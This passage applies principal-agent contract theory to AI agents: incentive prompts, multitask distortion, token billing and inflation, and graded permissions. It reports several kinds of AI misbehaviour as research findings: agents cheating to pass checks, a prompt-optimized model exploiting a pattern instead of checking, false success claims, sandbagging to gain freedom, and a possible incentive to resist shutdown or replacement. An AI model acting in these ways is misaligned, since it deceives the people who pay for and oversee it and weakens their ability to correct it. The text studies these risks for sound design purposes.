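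In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) found a similar result with 60 office tasks. A model's success rate was 87% when it was told that its bonus and continued employment depended on success and 90% when it was not, a difference well within chance. Su argues that this is because the message changed neither what the model could do nor what it would receive.

Models can nevertheless follow payoffs closely when the payoffs distinguish between two clear options. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), a model could keep a reward of 0.35 for itself or give it up and pay a fee to check a fact that would save another agent from an unsafe choice. Checking was worth 1 to the team, and the model received a share of that amount. With a fee of 0.1, the model gained from checking only if its share was above 45%. At a share of 40%, checking left the model 0.05 worse off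 but the team as a whole 0.55 better off.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when checking would lose it 0.05 and always did when checking would gain it 0.05. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra was almost as consistent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 checked in 98% of the cases where checking reduced its payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46%. Both Claude models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Their explanations sometimes mentioned the loss and put protecting the other agent first.

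Fable was much less generous when the other agent was a live model instead of a script. With a fee of 0.15, it checked only about 6% of the time, so its behaviour in one setting would have been a poor predictor of its behaviour in the other.

These findings are compatible. Malenfant's prompts gave the model a payoff of its own, and the model may have pursued it only because it was following instructions. Su and Belotti et al. offered a reward for doing well at something the model was already trying to do. The theory of hidden effort depends on agents responding to this second kind of incentive, and the evidence that models do is weak.

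Developers may be able to train models to respond more strongly to incentives. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found that the older GPT-4o cooperated too much in economic games and responded little to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximizing its payoff. They propose further training to give models a chosen set of preferences. A principal who can train an agent to want good work instead of money has less need of a contract. She also cannot expect a model to learn from past pay, as the learning agents discussed earlier do, unless someone records its payoffs for it or uses them in training.

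### When the measured result is only part of the job

Paying for one part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. Suppose a freelancer divides his time between a website's features, which the client can count, and its security, which she cannot measure. For a flat fee he will work ten hours, and he does not mind how he divides them, so he follows her instructions. Assume the site's value is the product of the hours spent on each part, so that a site with no features or no security is worthless. She asks for five hours on each and gets a site worth 25.

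If the client adds a bonus for each feature, the freelancer has a reason to spend all his time on features. Even if the bonus leads him to work 14 hours instead of ten, the site is worth 14 · 0 = 0 because he spends no time on security. A smaller bonus has the same effect, because any payment for features makes an hour on them more attractive than an hour on security. The client does best to pay no bonus unless she can measure security too.

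The result depends on the freelancer being willing to do some work for a flat fee. In the basic contract model he would do none, so the client would have to pay for results despite the distortion. A language model is like the willing freelancer because it normally attempts the whole job without a bonus. But its provider can save costs, and if it were paid only for features, it would have a reason to tune the model towards them.

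The same distortion can arise without payment. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) treats any evaluation rule as a contract, because people put effort into whatever improves their score. Optimizing an AI system for a score can have a similar effect. In one of Malenfant's experiments, an automatic method rewrote the instructions for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score in the checking game. The team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which the model checked fell from 51% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in those games was always the one with the highest stated value, so the model could avoid it without checking. The success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A client who paid for success in the original games would have paid in full for an agent that almost never checked.

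Agents also cheat outright, and a client may not notice. In tests that the security startup Gray Swan published in December 2026, agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

Undetected cheating can make a contract useless, as can the gaming of a biased judge. Suppose a careful model solves 40% of a client's jobs and never cheats. A cheaper model solves only 20%, but it cheats to get half of its failures past her check. In total, 60% of its work passes. The more she pays for a pass, the more the provider gains by running the cheaper model. Choosing a model that rarely cheats, or improving the check, would help her more than any change in the payment.

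### Contracts that leave things out

Measuring more results reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it, because nobody can write down everything that matters in advance. Economists call contracts with such gaps incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies this idea to the rewards developers use to train AI. In one example, a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room finds a vase in its path. If the robot pursues only that reward, it will knock the vase over. A human worker would walk around the vase even if the contract mentioned only boxes, because law and social norms supply the missing terms.

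Hadfield and Koh (2025) conclude in *An Economy of AI Agents* that even if AI agents optimize something, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." A client who hires an AI provider therefore depends on two incomplete agreements: her contract, which leaves out some of what she wants from the provider, and the training reward, which left out some of what the developer wanted from the model.

Training may make up for some of the terms that a contract leaves out. Fable's willingness to protect another agent at its own expense, at least in the scripted game, resembles the worker's care for the vase. If models behaved this way reliably, a contract could specify less.

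### Choosing a model and a token budget

A freelancer's methods may fit in a short table, but an AI provider can combine any model with any amount of reasoning. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* replaces the table with one curve for each model. A model that uses x tokens answers

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

percent of questions correctly. M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k determines how quickly it gets there. Each token costs the agent c, and we measure money so that one percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the client.

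If the client pays a share α of this value, the agent chooses x to maximize αq(x) − cx. It keeps adding tokens until the next one would bring in less than it costs. Writing τ = c/(Mk), the agent uses no tokens if α is at most τ. Otherwise it uses (1/k) ln(α/τ) tokens, which gives an accuracy of M(1 − τ/α). The client keeps

(1 − α) · M(1 − τ/α) = M(1 + τ − α − τ/α).

This is largest at α = √τ, for the same reason that the best share in Carroll's problem was √(c/R).

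With two models, the agent also has to decide which one to run. If the cheaper model becomes worthwhile at a lower share, the agent runs it first as the share rises, then switches to the better one at the switching threshold θ, provided θ is at most 1. Models also use some tokens before they produce any correct answers, and this fixed cost can shift the threshold.

The paper fits these curves to small open models. For Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, assuming that a token costs four times as much with the larger model, the threshold is about 0.367. The fitted curves imply the following:

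| Client pays | Model the agent runs | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Client's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.137 | Smaller | 510 | 43% | 37 | 3 |
| Just under 0.367 | Smaller | 690 | 47% | 30 | 14 |
| 0.367 | Larger | 590 | 70% | 45 | 14 |

The client does best at the threshold. If the larger model were the only one available, she would pay a share of just 0.227, but at that share the agent prefers the smaller model. The agent produces fewer tokens when it switches to the larger model, so a long answer is poor evidence that the client got the model she wanted.

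In simulations, a learning algorithm acting as the agent usually found thresholds within 10–15% of the predicted ones. The researchers mostly chose the costs to produce a threshold, so the tests are weak evidence of how often thresholds occur in practice. In some other pairings, the agent preferred the same model at every share. When the researchers asked a stronger language model to make the decision instead, it mostly chose the right model but not the right number of tokens.

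The approach reduces unlimited actions to a few figures per model, but those figures depend on the task. For the same two Llama models and costs, the threshold was 0.589 on questions from many academic subjects. The curves also leave out actions such as calling tools, hiring other agents or cheating. Dütting and colleagues list "vast and dynamic action spaces" among the open challenges for contract design. Carroll's theorem allows for unknown actions, but not for harmful ones that could greatly benefit the agent.

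### What billing by the token rewards

Suppose a provider bills per token, and a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $4 to produce with the promised model. The provider then earns $6 per million tokens, so doubling the length of an answer doubles its profit, whether or not the answer improves. Secretly running a cheaper model also raises the profit. Saig and colleagues address this substitution problem with payment for quality.

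The provider can also report more tokens than the model used. Customers can't easily check the count because the same word can be one token or several. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) describes a simple scheme in which the provider splits some tokens into shorter ones and checks whether the model could plausibly have produced the resulting sequence. If so, the provider bills for that sequence, and otherwise for the original one.

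With one small Llama model, this method could raise the bill by up to 11.2% when the model sampled from nearly all possible next tokens. When it sampled only from the most likely ones, which together had 90% of the probability, the increase was at most 0.28%, since fewer of the versions with more tokens looked plausible. Charging by the character would remove this incentive, because splitting a word does not change its length. Charging this way would not help with reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees.

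*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an independent auditor who receives information about how the provider generated each answer. The auditor updates a statistical test as evidence accumulates, much like the tests for clients who can leave at any time. However, in *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that such audits rely on evidence the provider supplies. They studied three auditing methods and found that a provider with ordinary commercial resources could inflate its bills despite them. They recommend evidence the provider doesn't control, such as secure hardware, cryptographic proofs or having a third party rerun the model.

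Paying by results avoids the problem of counting tokens, because extra tokens then cost the provider money and bring in nothing unless they improve the result. This is a strong practical argument for contracts, even if the model itself does not respond to money. But someone still has to verify the results, and the provider may not trust the client to do it. A client who alone decides whether a marketing campaign succeeded can save money by declaring it a failure. Sales records or automatic tests that both sides can see make the client's promise to pay more credible.

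Providers also have to be willing to offer payment by results. *Teaming Up with AI* suggests that payment for computing may remain standard if providers compete mainly on performance. If a few companies dominate the market, only large customers may be able to negotiate payment by results.

### Rewarding an agent over months

Some AI agents now keep a memory, an email account and a list of tasks for long periods. Su proposes to manage them somewhat like employees. Each agent has a basic computing budget and earns bonuses only for verified results. Its permissions grow with its record, first to read files, then to draft documents, send messages and run code. Spending money always requires the principal's approval.

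The prospect of future rewards can make current pay more effective. In the earlier two-step project, for example, later earnings reduced the payment needed for the first step. Permissions have the advantage that software can enforce them, so the principal's commitment does not depend on the agent believing a sentence in a prompt.

In Su's simulations, the full system more than doubled the value produced per unit of cost and reduced false claims of success from 33% to 12% of all claims. The simulated agent responds to incentives because Su programmed it to, so these figures do not show that a language model would. Most of the gain also came from sources other than incentives. Removing the part that matched models and computing to each task cut value per unit of cost by 79%, while removing the rewards for long service changed it by only 0.1%.

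The test with real models supports the same conclusion. Giving valuable tasks to a stronger model with more time to think, and allowing a second attempt after a failure, raised success on scheduling tasks from 60% to 100%. The bonus message had no detectable effect. The stronger setup cost 4.8 times as much, so by Su's measure it would have been worth the extra cost only if the cheaper setup had succeeded less than about 21% of the time.

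Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, gives a theoretical reason for expanding permissions gradually. At first, the agent may know much more than the principal about its own abilities and aims, which justifies restricting it. In one of Tian's examples, these restrictions shrink steadily as the agent's initial knowledge becomes less relevant. Restrictions that address hidden actions may have to stay. Evaluations also have a built-in bias, because a capable agent can pretend to be weak, but a weak agent may be unable to pretend to be capable. If good results lead to stricter limits, an agent that wants more freedom has a reason to underperform.

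Making continued work valuable to an agent also gives it a reason to resist being shut down or replaced. Su acknowledges this risk and tries to limit it with low initial permissions, random checks and resets that do not need the agent's consent. The forum post *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* argues that AI systems will probably not have much influence over the future if they can extract little or no agency rent, the pay an agent keeps above its costs. Su's bonuses are computing credits instead of money, but these too would let an agent do more. A principal who adopted the system today would accept these risks partly for bonuses and long-service rewards whose benefits Su's experiments did not detect.
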